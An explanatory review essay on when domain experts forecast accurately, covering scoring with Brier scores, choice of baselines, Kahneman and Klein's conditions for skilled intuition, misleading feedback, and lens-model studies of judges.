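# When domain expertise makes forecasts accurate

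## What is an accurate expert forecast, and what should it be compared with?

Doctors estimate how a patient will fare, economists how fast an economy will grow, and intelligence analysts whether a government will fall. Other people act on these estimates largely because a specialist made them. Psychologists have long checked such forecasts against what later happened, and the results differ sharply between professions. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), a review of this research, reports that the probabilities stated by weather forecasters, experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses closely match how often the events occur. Clinical psychologists and political commentators do only slightly better than novices, and some early studies found practising clinicians no better at diagnosis than psychology students.

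Each of these groups knows things that outsiders do not, so the amount of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. Larrick and Feiler look for the rest in two features of the task, how predictable the events are and what feedback the specialist gets. But people who say that experts forecast well, or badly, often mean different things by "expert" and "well", and they compare experts with different alternatives. Some of the apparent conflict in the evidence disappears once the definitions and comparisons are clear.

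### Who counts as an expert

People usually call someone an expert because of credentials, seniority or reputation. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson proposed a stricter definition, which Larrick and Feiler adopt. It defines expertise as knowledge of a particular field, gained through experience or training, that leads to "superior, reproducible performance" on the field's tasks. "Superior" implies a comparison with somebody. The performance must also be reproducible because one good record can come from luck. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, about one of them will get all ten right, but that person is unlikely to repeat it.

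*An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, a handbook that Ericsson co-edited, lists choosing stocks, treating psychotherapy patients and forecasting as tasks on which people nominated by their peers as experts sometimes did no better than novices. Harwell and Southwick, who reviewed Ericsson's work in 2021, call it a persistent misconception that reputation or length of experience is enough to identify an expert performer. There is no generally accepted definition of an expert, however. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* uses one from the psychologist Fernand Gobet, who defines an expert as someone whose results are vastly better than those of most of the population. This definition compares experts with the general public, which has been easy to outperform in political forecasting.

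A *domain expert* is someone with specialised knowledge of a field, gained by training or work in it, whether or not their forecasts are accurate. Accuracy cannot be part of the definition because the question is when experts forecast accurately.

Much of what a domain expert knows helps explain events but does not necessarily help predict them. Larrick and Feiler describe an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour but whose predictions correspond to nothing in reality. Even sound knowledge may not yield accurate predictions. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) notes that geologists understand earthquakes far better than they once did but still cannot say when and where the next one will strike. It also notes that before the Arab uprisings of 2011, intelligence analysts knew, and had often said,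 that Tunisia and Egypt contained forces capable of producing unrest. But those forces had been there for years, so analysts could not tell from them when unrest would break out.

Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson named this gap in *The Process-Performance Paradox in Expert Judgment*. Cognitive scientists, who study how experts think, regard expertise as a rare skill that takes long instruction and practice. Decision researchers, who study how well experts perform, tend to be sceptical. Both views can be true of the same person, because someone can have a rare skill and still perform poorly.

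### Keeping score

A forecast that something "might" happen can't be scored, because the word is too vague. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that it can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%. A forecast that can be scored specifies an event, a date and a probability. The time between the forecast and the outcome is its *horizon*. Accuracy generally falls as the horizon lengthens, and someone who forecasts a month later has seen another month of news, so a fair comparison needs forecasts made at the same time about the same events.

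Two properties of a set of forecasts matter most. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them occurs. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. Collins observes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of a book on political forecasting, that a fence-sitter can be perfectly calibrated and still discriminate poorly.

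The usual single measure, the *Brier score*, reflects both. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If 100 patients enter a clinic and 20 of them later develop a complication, the *base rate*, the frequency of the outcome in this class of cases, is 20%. A forecaster who knows nothing about the individual patients and says 20% for each of them has a squared error of 0.64 on each of the 20 who develop the complication and 0.04 on each of the other 80. These errors total 16, so the Brier score, their average over the 100 patients, is 0.16.

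Now a specialist examines the patients. She gives 90% to 30 of them, of whom 15 develop the complication, and 5% to the remaining 70, of whom 5 do. She can plainly tell patients apart, since half of her high-risk group fell ill and only one in fourteen of her low-risk group did. Yet her score is worse than the one earned by treating everybody alike:

| Her forecast | What happened | Patients | Squared error each | Total |
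|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Complication | 15 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 90% | None | 15 | 0.81 | 12.15 |
| 5% | Complication | 5 | 0.9025 | 4.51 |
| 5% | None | 65 | 0.0025 | 0.16 |

The total is just under 17, for a Brier score of about 0.170. Most of that total comes from the 15 false alarms at 90%. If she had sorted the patients the same way but given each group the frequency that actually occurred, 50% for the high-risk group and 7.1% for the low-risk group, she would have scored about 0.121 and comfortably beaten the base rate.

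These three scores separate her skill from her overconfidence. Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the calibration and discrimination components are differences between the scores of the forecasts as issued, the same forecasts with corrected probabilities, and the base rate. Her poor calibration worsened her score by about 0.048 (0.170 less 0.121, before rounding). Her discrimination improved it by about 0.039 (0.160 less 0.121), so the harm from her numbers slightly outweighed the benefit of her judgment of the patients. She could correct the numbers with a record of her past forecasts, which would show that when she says 90%, the event happens about 50% of the time. A forecaster who says 20% for everyone is already perfectly calibrated, and no correction of the numbers will make those forecasts distinguish one patient from another.

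The base rate in this calculation is the frequency in the very cases under test, which no real forecaster knows in advance. Merkle and Hartman, in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call the imaginary rival who uses it a "base rate judge". A forecaster whose older records suggested 30% when the true figure turned out to be 20% would score 0.170 here, the same as the specialist. The base rate is therefore somewhat harder to beat on paper than in practice, particularly where the past is a poor guide. The corrected figures of 50% and 7.1% also rely on hindsight.

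A Brier score also means little on its own. Kolassa's worked example of the same decomposition has 64 forecasts of an event that occurs 30 times. An event that happens nearly half the time is harder to predict than a rare one, and always forecasting the base rate here scores 0.249. Kolassa's forecasts score 0.199, beating that baseline by 0.05. The specialist scored better, at 0.170, but did worse than her own baseline. If an event happens once in a hundred cases, always saying 1% scores about 0.01 and requires no insight.

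Knowing more does not guarantee good calibration. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which information technology professionals and undergraduates estimated quantities such as the share of Americans who used online banking in January 2001. Each person also gave a range meant to contain the true value nine times in ten. The professionals' estimates were closer to the truth, but they gave narrower ranges, and both groups' ranges contained the true value less than half the time. These were estimates of existing facts, not forecasts, but as in the clinic, real knowledge came with too much confidence.

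### The rivals

"Accurate" is short for "more accurate than something". The something is the *baseline*, and researchers have used at least eight.

| Rival | Where its forecasts come from | What an expert shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Equal probability for every listed outcome | Some grasp of what is likely |
| Laypeople | Members of the public, or students of other subjects | That knowledge or effort helps |
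| Novices in the field | Trainees and recent entrants | That experience adds to basic training |
| Base rate | The past frequency of the outcome in similar cases | Ability to tell cases apart, with sensible probabilities |
| "No change" | The present value or state of affairs | Ability to foresee movement |
| Continued trend | The recent rate of change, carried forward | Ability to foresee turning points |
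| Fitted formula | An equation fitted to past cases | Better information than the equation has, or better use of it |
| Generalist forecasters | People who forecast across many subjects without specialised knowledge of most of them | That specialised knowledge adds to general forecasting skill |

The generalists in the last row include *superforecasters*, whom researchers select for a top record in scored forecasting tournaments.

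Whether experts look accurate can depend on which row we compare them with. The specialist in the clinic, who scores 0.170, easily beats a forecaster who says 50% for everyone but loses to one who says 20%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found much the same with real people in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which drew on some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and other professionals. They usually divided probability among three outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength. Chance meant assigning one third to each. According to Collins, the experts barely beat chance, clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, lost to simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past, and lost heavily to more sophisticated statistical models.

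That one set of forecasts could support any of four newspaper headlines. The usual one has been that experts are no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, Tetlock's image for chance. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2007), objected that the questions were too hard for the experts and too easy for the chimpanzees. Tetlock deliberately left out "dumb questions", on which experts would have done very well. He also offered only sensible ranges of answers, so a random guesser could not pick an absurd one, such as an economy growing a millionfold. Caplan added that the undergraduates, an elite group by most standards, did far worse than both chance and the experts.

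Caplan's objection holds for the comparison with chance, because how hard chance is to beat depends heavily on how the questions are written. It defends the experts less well in the comparison with extrapolation rules, which faced the same questions and answers and which Collins regards as the proper standard. Tetlock and colleagues defend the experts differently. They argue that participants in the 2005 study were promised anonymity and there were no public winners or losers, so the study measured what experts typically did and may have missed what they could do when they tried.

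"Laypeople" also differ widely in how much they know. Gardner and Tetlock think political and economic forecasts stop improving once the forecaster knows about as much as an attentive reader of a good news magazine, and that doctorates and professorships add close to nothing beyond that. An expert may therefore be much more accurate than an undergraduate with no interest in the subject but barely more accurate than an informed amateur. To avoid choosing a single comparison group, DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to predict the results of an experiment and gave the same task to doctoral students, undergraduates, business students and an online sample.

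Experts can also be compared with one another, but this can hide the skill they share. Scouts for American professional football teams predict fairly well which college players will succeed, and Larrick and Feiler judge that any team's staff would outperform a group of novices. But no team reliably outdoes the others, because all of them have invested in the same skill. A team owner who compares scouts only with each other will see differences due to luck, and would be wrong to fire them all for lack of skill.

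An expert's forecasts should be compared with whatever people would use without the expert. A hospital that has a tested formula should check whether its doctors improve on it. A ministry whose alternative is an uninformed guess can accept a lower standard. An expert who fails to beat the right alternative may still not be at fault, because the task may leave no room for skill. In *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, Tetlock and Gardner give the example of roulette, where nobody beats chance and it would be unfair to call the players stupid for that.

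### Groups and single forecasters

*Aggregation* means combining several people's forecasts into one, by a mean, a median, a weighted formula or a market. Unless all the forecasts are the same, their plain mean has a smaller squared error than they have on average. Suppose that three people give 90%, 60% and 30% to an event that then happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, an average of 0.22. The mean of their forecasts is 60%, with a squared error of 0.16. The difference, 0.06, is the variance of the three forecasts. For any set of forecasts, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance, so the mean's advantage is larger when people disagree more.

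Tetlock's experts show how misleading it can be to compare a group's average forecast with individuals' forecasts. He divided them by style of thought into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere, and "foxes", who draw on many. Individual foxes forecast better than individual hedgehogs. But Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, which beat about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs make extreme errors in opposite directions, which cancel out when averaged. Someone who compared the hedgehogs' average with individual foxes would have seen the average win roughly seven times in ten, and might have concluded that hedgehogs are the better forecasters.

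Accuracy also depends on how forecasts are combined. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock imagines several advisers who each tell a president that the probability of something is 70%. If they all rely on the same information, the answer is about 70%. But if one has satellite images, another an informant and a third intercepted messages, the combined evidence is stronger than any single part of it, so the right answer is higher than 70%. Some formulas push averages towards 0 or 1 for this reason. Tetlock and colleagues credit one with a 35% improvement over unweighted averaging in a tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies.

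A group whose forecasts have gone through a formula of this kind therefore has an advantage that doesn't come from its members' knowledge. The often-quoted finding that amateurs beat intelligence analysts by about 30% compares a tuned aggregate of the amateurs' forecasts with a prediction market of analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the forecasting company Good Judgment, say they have no data comparing individual amateurs with individual analysts. A cleaner design would use the same method to combine forecasts within a crowd of domain experts and within a crowd of generalists, then compare the results. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reviews the literature and reports only one study that compared two such crowds. In that study, which is unpublished, the generalists did about 3% better.

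## What must be true of a task before experience can teach good judgment?

Years of experience make weather forecasters reliably accurate, but not clinical psychologists. The best-known explanation comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), in which the psychologists Kahneman and Klein reported on several years of discussion about when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They had expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed.

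Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite experiences of expert judgment. In the Israeli army in the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. He felt that he knew each candidate and could tell how well they would do in combat. He still felt this way even when results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. He went on to study the errors of intuitive judgment, a line of research called "heuristics and biases". Klein began by studying fire commanders who made good decisions under severe time pressure. His work helped start "naturalistic decision making", the study of experienced people doing their real jobs.

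The two schools also compared professionals against different baselines. Klein's used the best practitioners in the same field, whom colleagues usually picked out, while Kahneman's preferred a formula that makes the best possible use of the information the professionals had.

Kahneman and Klein settled on two conditions for skilled intuition. First, the environment must have high *validity*, meaning a stable relationship between identifiable cues and either later events or the results of possible actions. Second, the person must have had an adequate chance to learn that relationship through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

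A task can have high validity even when its outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, a skilled player can recognise a favourable bet, though many favourable bets lose. Kahneman and Klein rate medicine and firefighting as fairly high in validity, and long-term political forecasts and the future prices of individual shares as close to zero. They argue that if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

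### Intuition as recognition

Both conditions follow from a theory of what intuition is. Herbert Simon, who studied how chess players think, held that it is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back stored information, which supplies the answer. A small child recognizes a dog in the same way, without knowing how. If Simon was right, people can have sound intuitions only where there are patterns to store, and only after they have met those patterns often enough.

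Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns. In one of their experiments, masters who glanced at a position from a real game remembered it better than novices did. Larrick and Feiler report that the masters had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The masters had learned the regularities of real games, which random positions lack.

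Klein and his colleagues found a similar process among fire commanders. A commander usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected him to compare two. He imagined carrying it out and went ahead if it seemed to work. If it had a flaw, he adjusted it, and he turned to another option only when he could not easily fix the first. Over more than a decade of real and imagined fires, these commanders had learned patterns that let them tell how flames would spread or when a house was likely to collapse.

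Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in intensive care units for newborns. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but could not at first explain how. The researchers went through specific incidents with them and identified a range of cues. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

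The nurses' case is good evidence that valid cues exist and that people can learn them without being able to name them. It is weaker evidence that the nurses were accurate, because Kahneman and Klein do not report how many healthy infants the nurses wrongly suspected of infection. A controlled experiment with doctors also supports the recognition theory. The researchers presented skin diseases as a photograph, as a written list of the features in the photograph, or as the list followed by the photograph. Trainees diagnosed more accurately when they read the list first. Experienced family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list. To Larrick and Feiler, this suggests that the experienced doctors already had a routine for finding the relevant cues and ignoring the rest.

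### Which professions, and which parts of them

The psychologist James Shanteau had reviewed the evidence profession by profession some years earlier. Kahneman and Klein present his results as two lists, and three professions appear on both.

| Good performance | Poor performance | On both lists |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

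Shanteau then looked for task features that separated the lists. Practitioners tended to perform well when they judged things, which don't change while someone examines them, and when problems recurred, could be broken into parts and had fairly predictable outcomes. They also had feedback and, often, decision aids. They tended to perform poorly when they judged human behaviour, in changeable and less predictable cases that seldom repeated, with little feedback and few aids.

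*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) used the difference to explain why two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts. Each group was describing the experts it had studied. Decision researchers had looked mainly at fields such as clinical psychology, and cognitive scientists at fields such as physics.

The lists are less useful for showing which feature lets experience teach good judgment, because the features occur together. A grain inspector has a stable object, a repetitive task and good feedback, while an intelligence analyst lacks all three.

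A profession is also too broad a category to assess as a whole. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists because they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule in professional life. An auditor may be good at judging hard data, such as unpaid customer bills, but bad at judging signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Accountants are on the good list, but *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* argues that in many public accounting tasks, experience alone is unlikely to teach people enough to become expert performers. Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, suggests that even within a single judgment, an experienced auditor's specific knowledge may help more with some steps, such as choosing which cues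 to look at, than with others.

Professionals have trouble recognizing the limits of their own skill. A psychotherapist or a financial analyst may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, which may justify their confidence in them. Feedback on their long-term judgments is late, sparse and ambiguous, so nothing corrects them when they are just as confident about those. The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to this. He found that weather forecasters and engineers typically resist giving opinions outside their own area.

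Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, makes the stronger claim that experts do worse than novices on problems that look like the ones they know but have different causes. Mars argues that the familiar features bring the wrong pattern to mind, and because it comes as easily as a correct one would, the expert has no reason to check it. A novice has no pattern to apply and proceeds more carefully. This is consistent with Simon's theory, but Mars offers no new data. The evidence for fractionated expertise shows only that experts' skill doesn't carry over to other tasks, not that it makes them worse at those tasks.

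### When feedback misleads

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment *kind* when feedback is prompt, complete and accurate, and *wicked* when it is late, missing or misleading. Larrick and Feiler compare the kindest environments to a video game, which has consistent rules, shows the result of every move immediately and lets the player try again easily.

Misleading feedback can make people confidently wrong, whereas late or missing feedback leaves them ignorant. Hogarth gives the example of an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected the patients he suspected and his forecasts came true. He would have had a good Brier score, because the score doesn't account for how outcomes come about.

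People often act on their predictions in ways that help make them come true. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, repeat an example from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, in which a busy waiter guesses which customers will tip well and gives them better service. The customers he neglects leave small tips, and he concludes that he is good at judging who will tip well. Weather forecasters don't have this problem because their actions don't affect whether it rains.

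In 1978 Einhorn and Hogarth described another problem. Managers see how the people they hired turn out but not how the applicants they rejected would have done. Suppose a manager interviews 200 applicants and hires the 100 who impress her most, and 70 of them do well. If 70 of the 100 she rejected would also have done well, her interviews did not help her choose, but if only 30 would have, they helped a great deal. Her records would look the same in both cases, even after she hired another thousand people by the same method, so experience alone cannot teach her whether she has any skill.

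She is also unlikely to doubt the interviews. In the experiments in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2021), participants preferred random interviews to no interview.

A shopkeeper faces a subtler version of the same problem. If she has stock left at the end of the month, she knows exactly what demand was, but if she sells out, she knows only that demand was at least as large as her stock. Suppose customers want 80, 100 and 120 coats over three months and she stocks 100 each month. She sells 80, 100 and 100, an average of 93, while demand averages 100. If she trusts that figure and stocks 93 a month when the same demand recurs, her average sales fall to about 89. Larrick and Feiler report an experiment with this kind of feedback in which people underestimated demand even though they knew the principles of managing stock and were rewarded for accuracy.

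Feedback can also be accurate but come from the wrong situations. A later paper, *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, distinguishes the setting in which people acquire information from the one in which they use it, according to its abstract as quoted in Brooker's *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019). Firefighters may learn a great deal from ordinary fires and still misjudge a skyscraper whose steel supports have lost their heat shielding. Hogarth's idea therefore also needs to require that the cases someone learns from resemble those they will have to judge.

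### Learning from other people's cases

Few doctors would be competent if they learned only from personal feedback. An emergency physician sees whether a patient survives the night but often not what happens a year later, and the patients who come back are not typical of those treated. Larrick and Feiler point out that a profession can learn what its individual members cannot. Thousands of studies have followed patients whom no single doctor could have followed, and medical students learn the results before they treat anyone. They then practise on real patients, supervised by a senior doctor who gives them the rapid feedback they may not get from the course of the disease.

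Learning from others can make up for a poor personal learning environment, but only if someone has checked the beliefs against outcomes. Doctors taught one another bloodletting for centuries although it harmed patients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and investors widely adopted a convenient formula for estimating how likely different investments were to fail together. The formula did not account for how mortgage failures could spread through the housing market. Larrick and Feiler conclude that a field should always have a few members trying to disprove its conventions, because some were wrong from the start and others stop being true.

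In life insurance, agreement can take the place of checking judgments against outcomes. Underwriters estimate how likely an applicant is to die during the policy, and a mistake may not come to light until 20 years into a 25-year policy. According to Wright and colleagues, firms assess junior underwriters by how closely their judgments match those of their seniors. This passes on the seniors' errors as efficiently as their knowledge, and nobody involved would notice the errors.

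Training may teach clinical psychologists most of what they can learn. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, cites a review of more than fifty comparisons of clinical psychologists with novices, which found that training improved accuracy but experience added virtually nothing. Bolger takes this to mean that there is not much to learn in the field. Another possible explanation is that practitioners learn the field's pooled knowledge in the classroom and then get too little feedback to add to it.

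A field can change these conditions. *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains* (Thomas and Lawrence, 2018) traces differences in skill between professions to outcomes that are hard to measure, poor feedback and a lack of accurate assessment tools or decision aids. The remedy depends on which of these problems a field has. Following up old cases would help the underwriters but would do little for people trying to predict share prices.

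### Practice that does not produce skill

Kahneman and Klein say that skill requires valid cues and good feedback. They also expect that where both exist, people with enough talent will eventually become skilled. Some cases suggest that this expectation is too optimistic.

Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, each with an immediate and unambiguous result. But Wright and colleagues report that dealers were no better calibrated than laypeople about how often certain kinds of hand occur. Wagenaar and Keren, who tested the dealers, thought they had no motive to pay attention. That is a plausible defence of the two conditions, but it adds a third, that people must attend to the feedback and want to improve. K. Anders Ericsson's research on practice similarly indicates that people stop improving when their work no longer challenges them, however many hours they put in.

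The results for soil judges are harder to explain. Shanteau lists them among the experts who perform well, and they can easily get laboratory tests to check their judgments. But an experiment Shanteau co-authored found that expert soil judges took account of materials in the samples that were irrelevant to the distinctions they were trying to make. Bolger suggests that those materials may matter for other common tasks, so the judges may have been ruling something out or simply following habit.

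Baseball scouts and managers had watched players for years and had extensive records to draw on, yet they overlooked important variables and gave too much weight to others, such as a player's appearance. Larrick and Feiler add that teams overvalued speed compared with power and patience at the plate until statistical analysis changed their minds. Kahneman and Klein say that the scouts and managers had ample opportunity to learn, but it may have been less ample than it looks. A scout waits years to learn how a young player turns out, sees little of what unsigned players might have become, and works among colleagues with the same beliefs. Scouts may therefore have had plenty of practice without much good feedback. But this explanation is hard to disprove, because with enough hindsight a critic can find some fault in the feedback of any expert who fails.

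Experts may also fail to beat novices because a task is too easy. High validity makes skill possible, but novices may have that skill too. Bolger describes a study in which rated chess players were no faster than unrated ones at noticing that a king was in check, probably because the board had so few pieces that everyone could see it.

### Recognising and forecasting

The nurses who detected infections were recognising an illness that had already begun. The illness itself produced the cues, and a blood test could soon show whether the nurses were right. Most professions on Shanteau's good list also judge something that already exists, such as an animal, a soil sample or a photograph, while many on the poor list must predict what a person, a market or a government will do.

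Someone can assess a current situation perfectly and still forecast badly, because later events will affect the outcome. Larrick and Feiler give the example of a financial analyst, who can value a company from its earnings and prospects but cannot reliably predict how its share price will change. A record of accurate diagnosis or sound valuation is therefore poor evidence that someone can forecast.

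A long horizon makes both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions harder to meet. More unforeseen events can intervene, so present cues are less reliable, and the forecaster gets less feedback. Someone who predicts tomorrow's weather every day sees about 3,650 results in ten years. Someone who makes a five-year forecast once a year sees about half a dozen in the same time, and the world may have changed since the first one. The problem is the long horizon rather than forecasting itself, since weather forecasters also predict the future. Fire commanders and nurses judge what will happen within minutes or hours, so their skill is a weak reason to trust anyone's intuition about the next decade.

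### Can anyone judge validity in advance?

Low validity can explain why experts fail in an environment only if there is evidence of it other than their failure. Kahneman and Klein come close to circular reasoning when they discuss politics. They admit that the outcome of Tetlock's study of political experts was not obvious when he began, and they infer from the experts' consistent failure that the task is impossible. They support the inference with a thought experiment: if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the 20th century would have been very different, but nobody can say how.

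The thought experiment is a good argument against trying to predict a century, but it explains Tetlock's results less well. Statistical models clearly beat the experts on his questions, so the answers were partly predictable and the experts did not make full use of that. Kahneman and Klein accept that a formula can use weak regularities where human judgment fails, so "low validity" would describe the political questions better than "zero".

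Wright and his co-authors reason similarly about underwriters. In one study, underwriters and students estimated the risks of dying from various causes. Both groups ranked the risks fairly well but gave figures that were too high, and the students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters did better only at some comparisons between causes. Wright and colleagues took this as a sign that underwriting is not truly "learnable", although insurance analysts are on Shanteau's good list. But here they also had evidence that did not depend on the scores, which was that a bad judgment can take decades to come to light.

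Wright and colleagues recommend examining a task before asking anyone for probabilities. This means checking whether the judge has had feedback on similar judgments, how long that feedback takes to arrive, whether the judge's own actions affect the outcome, and whether there is an external standard to check against. Anyone can answer these questions without knowing how accurate the judge is, so using the answers to predict accuracy isn't circular, and the prediction can be tested.

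Experimenters can also set the difficulty themselves. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* predicts that experts will outperform novices most on moderately structured problems and least on those with very high or very low structure. The experimenters gave both groups a complex, moderately ill-structured problem and altered some features of the task to make it more or less structured. On the moderately ill-structured problem, the experts chose fewer but more informative pieces of evidence and made more accurate judgments than the novices.

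Outside the laboratory, researchers can estimate how predictable a task is by fitting an equation to past cases and testing it on new ones. If the equation predicts well, the task is at least that predictable, even if experts do worse. If it predicts poorly, the outcome may be unpredictable, or the data may lack the right cue. Experts' own accuracy can underestimate how predictable a task is, as baseball scouts' results did for players.

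## How much of a judge's accuracy comes from the person and how much from the task?

Researchers can fit one equation to past outcomes and another to a judge's forecasts, using the same information in both. Comparing the two equations helps separate the difficulty of the task from the judge's shortcomings. This is the purpose of the *lens model*, which psychologists developed from the work of Egon Brunswik in the 1950s.

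Hillel Einhorn's study of cancer specialists is a typical use of the model. Three pathologists looked at 193 biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and judged how severe each case was. Einhorn then compared their judgments with how long the patients lived. The features of a slide are the cues, which act as a lens between the patient and the pathologist. Cues vary in how closely they are related to survival, on one side of the lens, and in how much they influence the pathologist, on the other. Judgments are accurate when the cues that influence the pathologist are also the ones closely related to survival.

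*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) reports that the correlation between pathologists' judgments of slides and patients' survival was almost exactly zero. The slides may have contained little information about survival, or the pathologists may have given the wrong features the most weight. They may also have judged similar slides differently on different occasions. The lens model measures each possibility separately.

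The lens model measures accuracy as a correlation, which is 1 when judgments rise and fall exactly in step with outcomes and 0 when the two are unrelated. A doctor who overestimates every patient's survival by a year can still have a correlation of 1. Lens model studies therefore measure something close to discrimination, but not calibration.

### The equation

In 1964 Ledyard Tucker gave the lens model equation the form that researchers still use:

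r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

It relies on two linear equations, one for the outcomes and one for the judgments. Each multiplies every cue by a weight and adds the results. The averages in the table come from *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a meta-analysis of 78 papers that covers 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments. A task environment is one judgment task under one set of conditions.

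| Term | Name | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_a | Achievement | Correlation between the judgments and the outcomes | 0.55 |
| G | Matching | Correlation between the predictions of the two equations | 0.81 |
| R_e | Predictability of the environment | How closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the outcomes | 0.79 |
| R_s | Consistency of the judge | How closely a weighted sum of the cues follows the judgments | 0.80 |
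| C | What the linear models miss | Correlation between the errors of the two equations | 0.05 |

Multiplying the averages for matching, predictability and consistency gives 0.51, and the second half of the equation adds about 0.02. The total of about 0.53 is slightly below the reported achievement of 0.55 because multiplying averages is not the same as averaging the products.

If the average judge became perfectly consistent, R_s would be 1 and the second term of the equation would be zero. Achievement would then be 0.81 × 0.79, or 0.64. Achievement would improve by about as much if the judge's matching became perfect and consistency stayed at its usual level.

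Now suppose predictability is only 0.4. The average judge's achievement falls to about 0.29. A judge with perfect matching and perfect consistency reaches a correlation of 0.4, which leaves 84% of the variation in outcomes unexplained, and cannot improve with further practice at weighing the same cues.

The ceiling applies only to a linear combination of the cues on the researcher's list. A pathologist might notice something that is not on the list, or know that two features matter only when they occur together. This knowledge would show up in C. A judge with perfect matching, a consistency of 0.9 and a C of 0.5 would reach 0.56 on the same task. But a C of 0.5 is far above average, so few judges would exceed the ceiling by this much.

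The averages are approximate. Karelaia and Hogarth's published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers and reaches the same main conclusions. The figure of 0.55 also overstates the accuracy of everyday judgment, because people could practise the task first in most of the environments. Achievement averaged 0.60 with practice and 0.44 without it. Kaufmann and colleagues excluded studies with feedback or practice, reasoning that professionals seldom get much of either at work, and found an average of 0.39 across 49 tasks.

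The main terms multiply, so accuracy cannot be divided into a percentage for the person and a percentage for the task. Researchers can instead compare how closely each term varied with achievement across environments. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, achievement correlated 0.77 with matching, 0.52 with consistency and 0.40 with predictability. They conclude that differences in accuracy had more to do with the judge's strategy, and how consistently the judge applied it, than with how predictable the task was.

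That ranking depends on which tasks researchers chose to study. Most were quite predictable, and predictability would have mattered more if the set had included more tasks with nearly random outcomes. Matching also depends partly on the task, averaging 0.88 when there were two or three cues and 0.71 when there were more.

### Replacing judges with models of themselves

*Bootstrapping* means replacing a judge with an equation that imitates the judge but, unlike any person, is perfectly consistent. (The statistical resampling method of the same name is unrelated.) For example, a psychologist rates some patients, a researcher fits an equation that predicts the ratings from the patients' test scores, and the equation rates the next patients. This method needs no record of how any patient turned out, whereas a formula fitted to outcomes does. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision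 making* recounts that Paul Meehl's 1954 book found formulas fitted to outcomes better than clinical intuition.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested bootstrapping on 29 clinical psychologists who had all judged the same 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists used each patient's scores on a personality questionnaire to rate how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical model's, and 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the others, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

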